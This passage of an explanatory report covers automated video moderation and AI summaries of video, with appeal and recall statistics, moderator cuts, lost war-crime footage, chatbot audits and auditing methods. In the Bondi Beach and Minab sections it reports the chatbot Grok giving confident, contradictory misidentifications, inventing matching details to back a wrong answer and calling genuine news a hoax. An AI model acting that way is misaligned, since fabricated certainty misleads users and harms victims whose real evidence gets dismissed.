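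Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. Instagram restored 559,393 posts in the EU after appeals in the first half of 2025, about 4 per cent of what it removed. But Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that just over 87 per cent of Instagram's removals worldwide were correct, so nearly 13 per cent were wrong. The two figures cover different places and months, but the gap suggests that most people whose posts Instagram wrongly removes never get them back. Meta also estimated that it made errors on fewer than one in every 1,000 of all posts, but that rate is low mainly because most posts are harmless.

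How often appeals succeed depends heavily on the type of rule. Instagram reversed 59 per cent of appealed removals for nudity, but only 16 per cent of those for hateful conduct. Reviewers can easily recognise a breastfeeding photo, while people can honestly disagree about an insult. A low reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers make the same mistakes as the software.

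According to the European Commission, users across all platforms had appealed 165 million decisions by February 2026 and won about 30 per cent of these appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed far fewer cases, just over 1,800 in the first half of 2025, and that platforms lost 52 per cent of the disputes these bodies resolved.

### Harm that nobody flagged

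These figures leave out harmful videos that stayed up because no software or user flagged them. Since the second half of 2025 the platforms have also had to report recall, which should fill this gap. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures the platforms reported, shown here in per cent.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
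|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| YouTube (not advertisements) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is almost useless here because so few posts break the rules. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 per cent even though its software misses about half of the violations. If YouTube calculated its three numbers from the same sample, about 1.1 per cent of the items in it broke the rules, and the software caught one in 670 of those violations. Software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9 per cent accurate on that sample.

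YouTube's software is almost certainly better than the recall figure suggests. Google writes that automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of the content it acts on, and that people may then confirm the decision. The recall figure may therefore count only the content that software removed without human review.

TikTok's recall of 93.8 per cent may not be a true recall figure, because it is identical to the share of its removals that it made without human review. If TikTok reported that share as its recall, the number does not measure how much harmful video it missed, because it counts only violations that TikTok found.

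Random checks of all videos, flagged or not, can measure missed harm. YouTube does something close to this by sampling views, sending the videos to reviewers, and estimating the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. The estimate was 0.10 to 0.12 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14 to 0.15 per cent in the second. This is the most useful public number on missed harm, although it leaves out spam and gives little weight to a threat that only 40 people in one town have watched.

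Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content accounted for 0.15 to 0.16 per cent of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The company also announced that it would start using AI to help produce these estimates. If the models that moderate posts are similar to those that measure what moderation missed, the estimates will omit harmful content that both overlook.

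Tests by outsiders are small and often partisan, but they cover things that company figures leave out. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist posts to Instagram in January and February 2026. Instagram removed 7 per cent of them, according to Israel National News. The ADL chose the posts and judged which were hateful, so its figure isn't an estimate of the share of all hateful posts that Instagram catches, but it does show that reporting a post often doesn't get it removed.

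Company reports also don't match the EU's public database, where platforms must submit an entry for each decision. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but Trujillo and colleagues found only about 170,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database entries as fully automated.

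The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Google says the accounting firm EY completed its second audit of YouTube in August 2025. The marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG (2026). These audits test whether a company meets its legal duties, such as explaining its automated tools and publishing indicators of their accuracy. A platform could meet all these duties with a classifier that misses half of the violations, so an audit is a poor substitute for testing the classifier on a random sample of videos.

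### Can a model do a reviewer's job?

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compares the two on a narrower task, deciding which videos are unsuitable for a brand to advertise beside. Versions of Gemini, GPT and Llama received frames, thumbnails, text and transcripts, much as a professional reviewer would. The human reviewers were more accurate but much more expensive. The models are now out of date, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed.

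Using a cheap model to handle routine cases and pass doubtful ones to a person would make sense if the model could identify the doubtful ones. It may miss them when the harm lies in how the parts of a video combine. The commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested did badly on such videos.

Meta says its newest systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. These are useful gains, but Meta gave only averages, which can hide worse results in particular languages.

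Instagram's own figures show large differences between languages. Meta reports the share of automated removals that it later reversed, for EU posts in the first half of 2025:

| Language | Reversed | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| English | 6.7% | 310 |
| Maltese | 9.1% | 1 |
| Estonian | 16.8% | 3 |
| Dutch | 21.3% | 111 |
| Danish | 22.1% | 23 |

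Danish posts were more than three times as likely as Spanish ones to be restored after an automated removal. A shortage of reviewers doesn't fully explain this, because Maltese has one reviewer and a fairly low restoration rate. However, the Maltese rate might be low because of poor review, if nobody is available to spot the mistakes. Every language has a higher rate than the 4.1 per cent that Meta gives for Facebook and Instagram together, so a reader who saw only the combined figure would underestimate the problem.

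Companies can measure the accuracy of automated decisions more directly, as Google has done for Google Maps. People checked random samples of these decisions in each language, and accuracy ranged from 72 per cent in Maltese to 94 per cent in Greek. Google's report for the same period has no equivalent figures for YouTube.

### Fewer moderators

Platforms are replacing moderators before outsiders can tell how well the replacement works. TikTok told the EU in October 2024 that it had 6,354 moderators for the region, and its latest figure is 3,738. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain have lost their jobs.

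Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to do more than 90 per cent of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

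Meta says it is relying more on AI for moderation to improve detection and reduce mistakes. Its new tools are better at spotting scams, fake celebrity accounts and sexual solicitation, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* adds that Meta also argues AI suits the repetitive review of graphic content, while people will still handle account appeals and reports to the police.

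Sparing people from graphic content is a strong reason to automate moderation. Moderators can spend whole shifts watching killings and child abuse, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Meta's contractor in Kenya was accused of mistreating its badly paid staff. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a blogger's complaint that critics condemn the trauma when people moderate and the job losses when AI does. But a platform could use AI to spare people the worst footage and still employ enough moderators to hear appeals, which seldom concern such material.

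Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some at half their former size or less, and that the company's AI moderation software handles nuance badly, especially outside English. One of them said that getting help with a difficult case had become much harder, even for users who know someone at the company. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of that rise may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown. Meta denies any political bias and points out that users can appeal.

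TikTok's moderators have objected too. Moderators in Berlin went on strike in 2025. In London, the company announced hundreds of job cuts a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. Some of the dismissed workers are fighting the decision, according to Elton (2026) in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that cuts to safety teams will do the most damage in countries where online abuse has already led to violence offline. This prediction is reasonable, given how unevenly Instagram's software performs even among the EU's official languages.

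In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta doesn't let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). One of its concerns was that users apparently couldn't add an explanation or evidence to an appeal. If an uploader can't explain that a video documents a crime, the second reviewer, human or automated, has to work that out from the same footage that the first reviewer misjudged.

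### Closed accounts

Wrongly closing an account harms its owner more than wrongly removing a video, because the owner also loses everything else they have posted. Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 92 per cent of them automatically. Their owners made 11.9 million complaints, and Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts.

Most of the accounts Instagram closed were fake or otherwise inauthentic, and mass automation is hard to avoid in such cases. Excluding these and fraud cases, Instagram closed 6.4 million accounts, received 3.3 million complaints and restored 1.7 million accounts, about one for every four it closed. Some of the restored accounts were closed in an earlier period, and some owners may have won their complaints by supplying new information, such as proof of age. Even so, the ratio is very high for a penalty this severe.

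A ban can also carry a serious accusation. In July 2025 the BBC reported on people whom Instagram had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored accounts after the BBC contacted Meta's press office about the cases, but people who don't know a journalist can't get help that way.

Some people never win an appeal against an automated decision. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and Google closed his account. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

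A single fault can affect many people at once. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its wrongful enforcement for a very brief period in late 2025. The Oversight Board has since agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

EU users can also turn to Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside dispute bodies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it hears cases about suspended accounts, removed posts and harmful posts that a platform left up. In its first months, to August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, more than 3,300 of them within its remit, and issued about 1,500 decisions. It complained that platforms, especially YouTube, were not cooperating. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

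### Lost evidence of war crimes

A video that a witness filmed at a hospital may show a war crime. If the platform removes it, investigators may lose the evidence and may never learn that it existed.

Residents and local journalists filmed much of the war in Syria and posted it on YouTube. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. That August, the New York Times reported that the software had removed thousands of videos that could have helped document atrocities. YouTube also closed whole channels. It restored some of the material after human rights groups complained.

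The Syrian Archive, which activists founded in 2014, was already saving such footage. It is now part of Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that also keeps archives on Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. Archivists download a copy of each video and record where and when it appeared. They also compute a hash, which can be used to ban a video but here lets a court check later that nobody has altered the file.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* cites the Syrian Archive's estimate that at least 21 per cent of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued from Syria were no longer online. Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 pieces of social media content cited in its own reports and found that 619, or 11 per cent, were gone. Some uploaders had probably deleted their own posts, so moderation doesn't account for the whole loss. However, both counts include only material that somebody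 had found and recorded before it disappeared, so they miss footage that software blocks at upload.

Courts use videos from social media as evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court relied partly on such videos when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of 33 killings. Police with a court order can ask a platform for a deleted video if they know about it, but journalists and human rights groups, who often find the evidence first, have no such power.

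The problem has continued in more recent wars. In 2023 the BBC tested Instagram and YouTube by uploading four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube age-restricted three, then removed all four about ten minutes later. The BBC appealed, arguing that the videos contained evidence of war crimes, and lost. Four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, but the removals were so fast that an archivist would have had little chance to save copies.

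Google still acknowledged in 2025 that algorithms can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, and gave this as a reason for keeping human reviewers. That year, Instagram reversed 52 per cent of the removals that users appealed under its rules on dangerous organisations, and the same share under its rules on graphic violence. These rules are the most likely to catch war footage, but the published totals don't show how much of it they caught. Uploaders who have been killed, have fled or have lost their internet connection can't appeal.

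Better models should help, because they can use the speech, the caption and the surroundings to tell a witness from a propagandist. But they can't prevent deletions that a platform makes for other reasons. The Intercept reported that YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups in October 2025 because of US sanctions, deleting more than 700 videos.

Platforms could remove a video from public view and still keep a copy. An EU regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since 2022, already requires them to keep removed material for six months, so that uploaders can contest the removal and the authorities can investigate terrorism. Six months is too short for war crimes, which courts often try a decade or more after the event. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent body to preserve removed material that might be evidence.

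Such an archive would also hold images of the dead, and of survivors whom the attackers in the footage might still want to find and kill. Its managers would have to decide who could search it, including whether a government could search for the faces of people who had filmed its soldiers.

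## AI summaries of video and public debate

Many people now learn what a video contains from software instead of watching it. YouTube has an Ask YouTube button below many of its videos, which viewers can use to get the main points, ask questions or jump to a particular moment. More than 140 million users tried it in June 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In May, YouTube (2026) announced a second version that answers a search with a compilation of videos from the whole catalogue. On the social network X, users tag the chatbot Grok under a clip to ask whether the clip is real.

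These survey figures cover news in general, not video specifically. One in five Britons use AI to get news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Across nine countries, an average of 20 per cent of respondents had seen an AI news summary in bullet points (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Most users probably stop at the answer, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

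### Words without pictures, pictures without words

A video summary may be based on a transcript, sampled frames, or both, and the reader often can't tell which. *How to Use Gemini AI to Summarize YouTube Videos* describes a test of an earlier version of Google's Gemini on a television interview. Gemini picked out the talking points and added timestamps, but it couldn't identify where the interview took place or describe how the participants behaved.

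A transcript leaves out a chart on the wall, a banner, a long silence and an audience walking out. It also loses the tone that signals sarcasm, so a summary may report a politician's joke as a promise. Video frames without sound leave out most of what a speaker says, including names and sums of money.

Google plans to rely more on a video's images. In September 2026 it said that the button below videos would use a new system "in the coming months", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube*. The system lets Gemini choose which frames, audio or transcript passages to inspect. In Google's tests, it was up to 7 per cent more accurate than processing one frame a second, and up to 66 per cent cheaper. YouTube's help page did not explain at the time how the existing feature analysed a video.

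Even a model that receives every frame and every word may be unable to tell where and when a clip was filmed. Two burning buildings in different cities can look much the same. People who verify footage therefore compare the buildings with satellite images, for example, or search for older copies of the clip.

### Bondi Beach and Minab

In December 2025, attackers opened fire at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Asked about a verified clip of the struggle, the chatbot Grok answered that it showed "a man climbing a palm tree in a parking lot" and might be staged. Grok also misidentified another scene from the attack as footage of Cyclone Alfred, and a picture of al Ahmed as one of an Israeli hostage. It corrected the cyclone answer only after a user pressed it to check again. The news agency AFP found these errors, which The Standard reported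 in *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*.

Grok also sometimes gave the rescuer's name as "Edward Crabtree". That name came from a website, apparently written by AI and registered on the day of the attack, according to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*. When the publication asked xAI, Grok's developer, for comment, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies". AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* describes an article that cited Grok to suggest that a photo of a wounded man was fake. Grok had been asked whether the image looked staged.

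On 1 March 2026, Grok gave three different answers about a video of a ruined primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026). US strikes had hit the school on 28 February, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). Grok told some users that the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others that it showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later that day it correctly told some users that the video came from Minab.

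All three answers sounded equally certain. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to an old NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. It then listed details that supposedly matched, including a silver car. A reporter, Nilo Tabrizy, established where the video was filmed by matching the building to a location in Minab.

By then, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, some users had relied on Grok's mistaken answer that a genuine picture of the school was old, and others had accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE of publishing a fake. Grok repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found the Peshawar story in a viral post on X, but it is unclear whether the post or the chatbot's answer came first.

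Grok's answers depended on the language of the question. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, an organisation that works on internet access for Iranians, describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Asked in English, Grok identified it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. Asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a US journalism school, told ASL19 that the wording of a question can push a model towards an answer. He recommends asking only for what is visible, such as the text on signs or parts of the picture too blurred to identify, since a question like "Is this real?" invites a guess.

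False doubt about real footage may be worse than belief in a fake, because it harms people who are already victims. When Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of graves dug for the Minab children, some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Researchers named this problem the "liar's dividend" in 2018. As fakes become more convincing, real evidence becomes easier to dismiss. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation only has to create "an interval of doubt". A chatbot can create one without anybody lying, as happened when Grok's replies to users wrongly placed images of the graves in Jakarta.

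### What the audits measured

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest audit of AI answers about news. Staff at 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and included answers that attributed false claims to a broadcaster. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25 per cent. The audit did not focus on any one medium, so its error rate is not an error rate for video.

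The study does not seem to have been repeated in full. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Chatbots have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the 45 per cent figure is probably too high for current ones.

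A British fact-checking charity has run a smaller test that bears more directly on video. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) put neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, shortly before it published each article. It asked again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Seventeen of the 33 concerned video:

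- In nine, a model gave the wrong place, date or occasion. Two Gemini models and Grok placed a Russian gas explosion in Belfast.
- In seven, a model took generated or fictional footage for real. ChatGPT accepted a clip from a video game as Israeli missile defences.
- In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

Full Fact did not publish the number of correct answers, so an error rate can't be calculated from these figures. Some of the wrong answers were detailed. When asked about a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT named an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street in Tel Aviv. A reader would reasonably take such detail as a sign that somebody had checked.

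Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection to the models is fair, but the retest is less convincing because Full Fact's articles were online by then and chatbots can find them. Every model that had been wrong about one miscaptioned campaign video got it right after Full Fact published its article. However, six errors came after publication, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got the market fire wrong.

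OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the video files. A model that received only a link may have answered from text about the video without processing any of its frames. That makes the test a poor measure of ChatGPT's ability to interpret images. However, someone who pastes in a link would get the same kind of answer and might assume the software had examined the clip. X did not respond to Full Fact.

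Chomnalez and Marchl of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested whether chatbots recognise generated footage when they do receive the file (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026). They used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos of false news stories and removed the visible watermark with a free online tool. They then asked each chatbot two questions about each video, whether it was real and whether it was AI-generated. The table gives percentages of each chatbot's 40 answers.

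| Chatbot | Failed, no watermark | Failed, watermark visible | Disclosed that it can't detect AI video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95 | 30 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | 92.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini | 78 | 0 | 10 |

The test counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is harsh, since "I can't tell" would have been the honest reply. It also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. Even so, given these results, an answer of "real" is almost no evidence that a clip is genuine. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and Grok answers "real" for 95 per cent of fakes and for every genuine clip. The chance that a clip it calls real is genuine is then 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent.

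OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could not determine whether content was AI-generated. Google said the verification it had announced was only for content made with its own AI, which carries an invisible mark called SynthID. Fact-checkers at RTVE used Google's tool to confirm that a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, posted by an Iranian embassy, was made with Google's software.

According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly accepted an altered photograph from a White House dinner as authentic in September 2026, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence. The case involved only one still image, but it suggests that the answer users got depended a good deal on which chatbot they asked.

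### Did anyone change their mind?

The audits measure how often answers are wrong and the surveys measure how many people use the tools, but neither measures what people believed after reading an answer. A fake video of a bombed airport from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran had almost 7 million views, and hundreds of users asked Grok about it, Michigan Public (2025) reports. That is at most about one user for every 7,000 views. Grok's replies contradicted each other from one minute to the next. Other people could read them too, but nobody knows how many did.

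Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians who doubted in June 2025 that the strikes were killing civilians, and trace this doubt largely to decades of lies by the Iranian state, so the case doesn't show how much AI contributed. Researchers could isolate AI's effect by showing similar people the same clip with a correct AI answer, a wrong one or none, and asking them a week later what had happened.

### Five true sentences

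A summary can mislead without containing an error. Suppose a town council meets for three hours, and a resident who missed it reads this:

1. The council discussed next year's budget.
2. The finance officer said the library costs £400,000 a year.
3. Residents spoke for and against closing it.
4. Police removed a man who shouted at the mayor.
5. Councillors voted by seven to five to close the library in April.

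Every sentence in the summary is true, but the recording also shows that the shouting lasted 40 seconds and that 23 of the 25 residents who spoke about the library wanted to keep it. The finance officer said the council would still pay £250,000 a year for the building after the closure because of the lease. One of the seven councillors who voted for closure owns the property next door, and had declared this two hours before the vote.

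A reader of the summary would think that the town was divided, that the closure would save £400,000 and that its opponents were unruly. But five other true sentences, about the 23 residents, the lease and the property next door, could make an ordinary, lawful vote look like a scandal. Three hours of speech is about 27,000 words and the summary has fewer than 50, so there is no neutral way to choose what to include. If the councillors voted by raising their hands, a summary drawn from the transcript might not be able to list who voted which way.

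Timestamps do little to solve this, because a reader who clicks on all five sentences will find each one accurate but see nothing that leads to the lease.

Reporters also choose what to include, and a local paper might well have opened with the shouting. But the reporter signs the story, and someone who was at the meeting can complain to an editor. Luis Jiménez of the EBU argues that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. The EBU's members compete with those companies for audiences, but he is right that a reader can't find out why the software left something out. Two neighbours who word their questions differently may also get different accounts of the same meeting, and neither will know. The EBU and BBC toolkit on errors in AI news answers lists being too sensitive to wording as a separate fault.

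Software that answers a search from several videos also selects those videos. Search Engine Journal notes that YouTube has not explained how it chooses the main citation, beyond saying that its ranking prioritizes relevance, engagement and quality. If a 40-second clip of shouting from a debate about a library has drawn more viewers than the full recording, a search answer about the library may well rely on the clip.

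Whoever films an event chooses what to show before any software selects from the footage. In May 2025 a video of Palestinians cheering at an aid site in Rafah went viral, and many people called it AI-generated. The forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot describe it as real footage used as propaganda, to suggest that Palestinians welcomed an aid operation at which people had been killed. A chatbot that only confirmed the video was real would have been correct, but it would not have told its user about the killings.

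The audits provide little evidence about selection. Full Fact looked for false statements and NewsGuard for undetected fakes, so neither method would have flagged the council summary. The EBU and BBC study tested answers to news questions, not summaries of individual recordings. This evidence does not establish how often commercial tools slant their summaries of speeches, hearings or debates, or in whose favour.

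### Access and reporting

Without machine summaries, some people would have no access to a video. A deaf viewer can read what a council said without waiting for somebody to caption the meeting. A blind viewer needs the visual information that a transcript leaves out, so the move towards answers based on the pictures should help blind people most. But they are the least able to notice when a description is wrong, so they would benefit especially from answers that indicate uncertainty.

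The software also lowers language barriers. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask YouTube on the watch page when viewing videos*, the feature works in more than 40 languages, including Khmer, Uzbek and Burmese. Someone in Hanoi can ask in Vietnamese about a lecture in English. But people in Kenya and Ethiopia can't use the feature in Swahili or Amharic, though it is available in both countries, and Italian isn't supported either.

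Journalists and researchers gain most from search. A local reporter with 200 hours of council recordings could search for every mention of the library, or every declaration of interest, and watch those moments. This is safer than relying on a summary because the reporter goes back to the recording, can quote the councillor's own words, and loses only a minute on a wrong result. The search can still miss relevant passages.

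The same tools could help fact-checkers find the original of a recycled clip. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) concerns genuine footage with a false caption, and old or unrelated footage caused many of the errors in the charity's trial. An index that included the first upload, with its date and place, could settle such a case in seconds. This would work only if archives had kept the footage and somebody had correctly recorded where it came from.

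## How these systems can be tested and limited

The audits of AI news answers counted false statements but paid little attention to omissions. Omissions are hard to count in every kind of video software. An operator can open the clip behind a false alert and dismiss it, but a fall that the software overlooked raises no alert. To find it, someone would have to watch the footage that the software set aside as uneventful, which the customer bought the software to avoid. This is why the French operators could report their false alarms in detail but could say little about their misses.

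Auditors can estimate how many events the software misses by watching a random sample of the footage it discarded, planting events to see whether it finds them, or comparing its output with an independent record.

### Watching a random sample

Suppose the software discards a million ten-second clips in a month. An auditor watches 300 of them, chosen at random, in 50 minutes and finds nothing that the software should have reported. If the software had missed something in a share *p* of the discarded clips, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

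(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The chance that an auditor finds no misses in 300 clips drawn at random from a million is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, where *p* is the miss rate. If the auditor finds none, they can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.01, so the million clips could contain up to about 10,000 misses, or none. The upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clips watched, so 3,000 clips without a miss, which take more than eight hours to watch, would still allow 1,000 misses.

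The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every miss. An auditor who notices only eight in ten and finds none in 300 clips can rule out only totals above 12,500 misses.

Random samples work badly for rare events. If a shop had 50 thefts in the month and the software missed 20, its recall was 60 per cent, but only 20 of the million discarded clips show a theft. The auditor would have to watch about 139,000 clips, which takes 386 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of them.

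Auditors can find missed thefts faster by concentrating on clips that scored just below the alert threshold. If 16 of the 20 thefts are among the 10,000 highest-scoring clips below it, watching about 1,700 of those clips gives the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, in under five hours. The other four thefts scored lower, perhaps because the software described a man hiding a bottle as a man checking his phone. Only a sample from all the clips below the threshold can find those, so an auditor needs both kinds of sample.

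### Planted clips and other people's records

Auditors can test how well the software finds rare events by planting clips of them in the footage, because they then know where the events are. If the software finds 90 of 100 planted thefts, its recall (the share of events it finds) is probably between 83 and 94 per cent for thefts of that kind. Recall may be much lower for real thefts, because they seldom happen in good light in the middle of the picture.

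In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) measured how difficulty affects a related task, matching a photograph of a seized knife to a catalogue. The two University of Surrey computer scientists tested KnifeHunter, a tool they helped build that British police use. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how highly the right matches rank, it scored 86.5 on moderately difficult photographs and 65.3 on hard ones, many of them from knife-crime investigations. Adding about 125,000 irrelevant images to the catalogue lowered these scores by only 0.8 and 1.9 points. That archive is small compared with what a city's cameras record, but the result suggests that auditors should first make sure their planted clips are as poor in quality as real footage.

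An independent record, such as a shop's accident book, gives a third estimate. Suppose the book lists 30 falls and the software flagged 24 of them, which suggests a recall of 80 per cent. If the software flagged 40 real falls in all, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The software and the book together contain 46 different falls, so by this estimate both missed about four. The estimate holds only if the two records miss falls independently. In practice, both tend to include a bad fall in the middle of the shop and miss a slip in a dark corner by somebody who then limps home. The method therefore tends to overstate recall.

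### A test on police footage

Mustafa and Husain also tested whether models can describe body camera footage from the pictures as well as the sound. They knew of no earlier published test of this. They used 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, totaling 118 minutes, and asked four systems to list events such as handcuffing, searches and Taser use.

| System | Reported events the footage did not support | Speech attributed to the wrong kind of speaker | Event detection (F1) |
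|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 13.6% | 27.7% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 49.7 |

On the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, no system had an F1 score above 49.7 out of 100. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. These low scores matter for protests, where police and demonstrators often disagree about what happened.

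The recordings are few and unusually violent, and Google has since released Gemini 4, so these error rates do not represent the best current software on a routine shift. The test probably also undercounts misses. Two AI models made the first list of events, which people then corrected against the video, so any event that both models and the people overlooked would not count as a miss.

Another AI model judged whether the footage supported each reported event. It agreed with human judges on 96 of 100 events and accepted one of the 25 they rejected. But 25 is a small sample, so the true rate at which it wrongly accepts events could be as high as one in five.

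### When human review works

Mustafa and Husain conclude that a person must check every output against the footage before it enters a police record. The main worry about such checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, people in aviation and monitoring jobs have acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems did not flag. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

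The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Five of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by hurrying. This fits the French trial, in which trained staff dismissed most of what the software flagged. Expertise may protect a detective less when there are 50 clips to check before the end of a shift, because the detective also has a reason to hurry.

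How the software presents its answer also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes made people rely on a machine too much. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the right ten seconds of video should therefore help reviewers more than a paragraph of the model's reasoning. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helped. A video reviewer could watch the clip and note what happens before seeing the caption. In the Doritos case, Omnilert's reviewers received the image already flagged as a possible gun.

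More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to spot a false face match depends on the algorithm that produced it and the algorithm's security setting. A plausible reason is that a strict system sends reviewers only close lookalikes. Suppose a lax system produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 80, while a strict one produces 30 and reviewers catch 12. The strict system produces 70 per cent fewer false matches, but the number reviewers miss falls only from 20 to 18. An operator could measure the real figures by mixing clips with known errors into the reviewers' queue.

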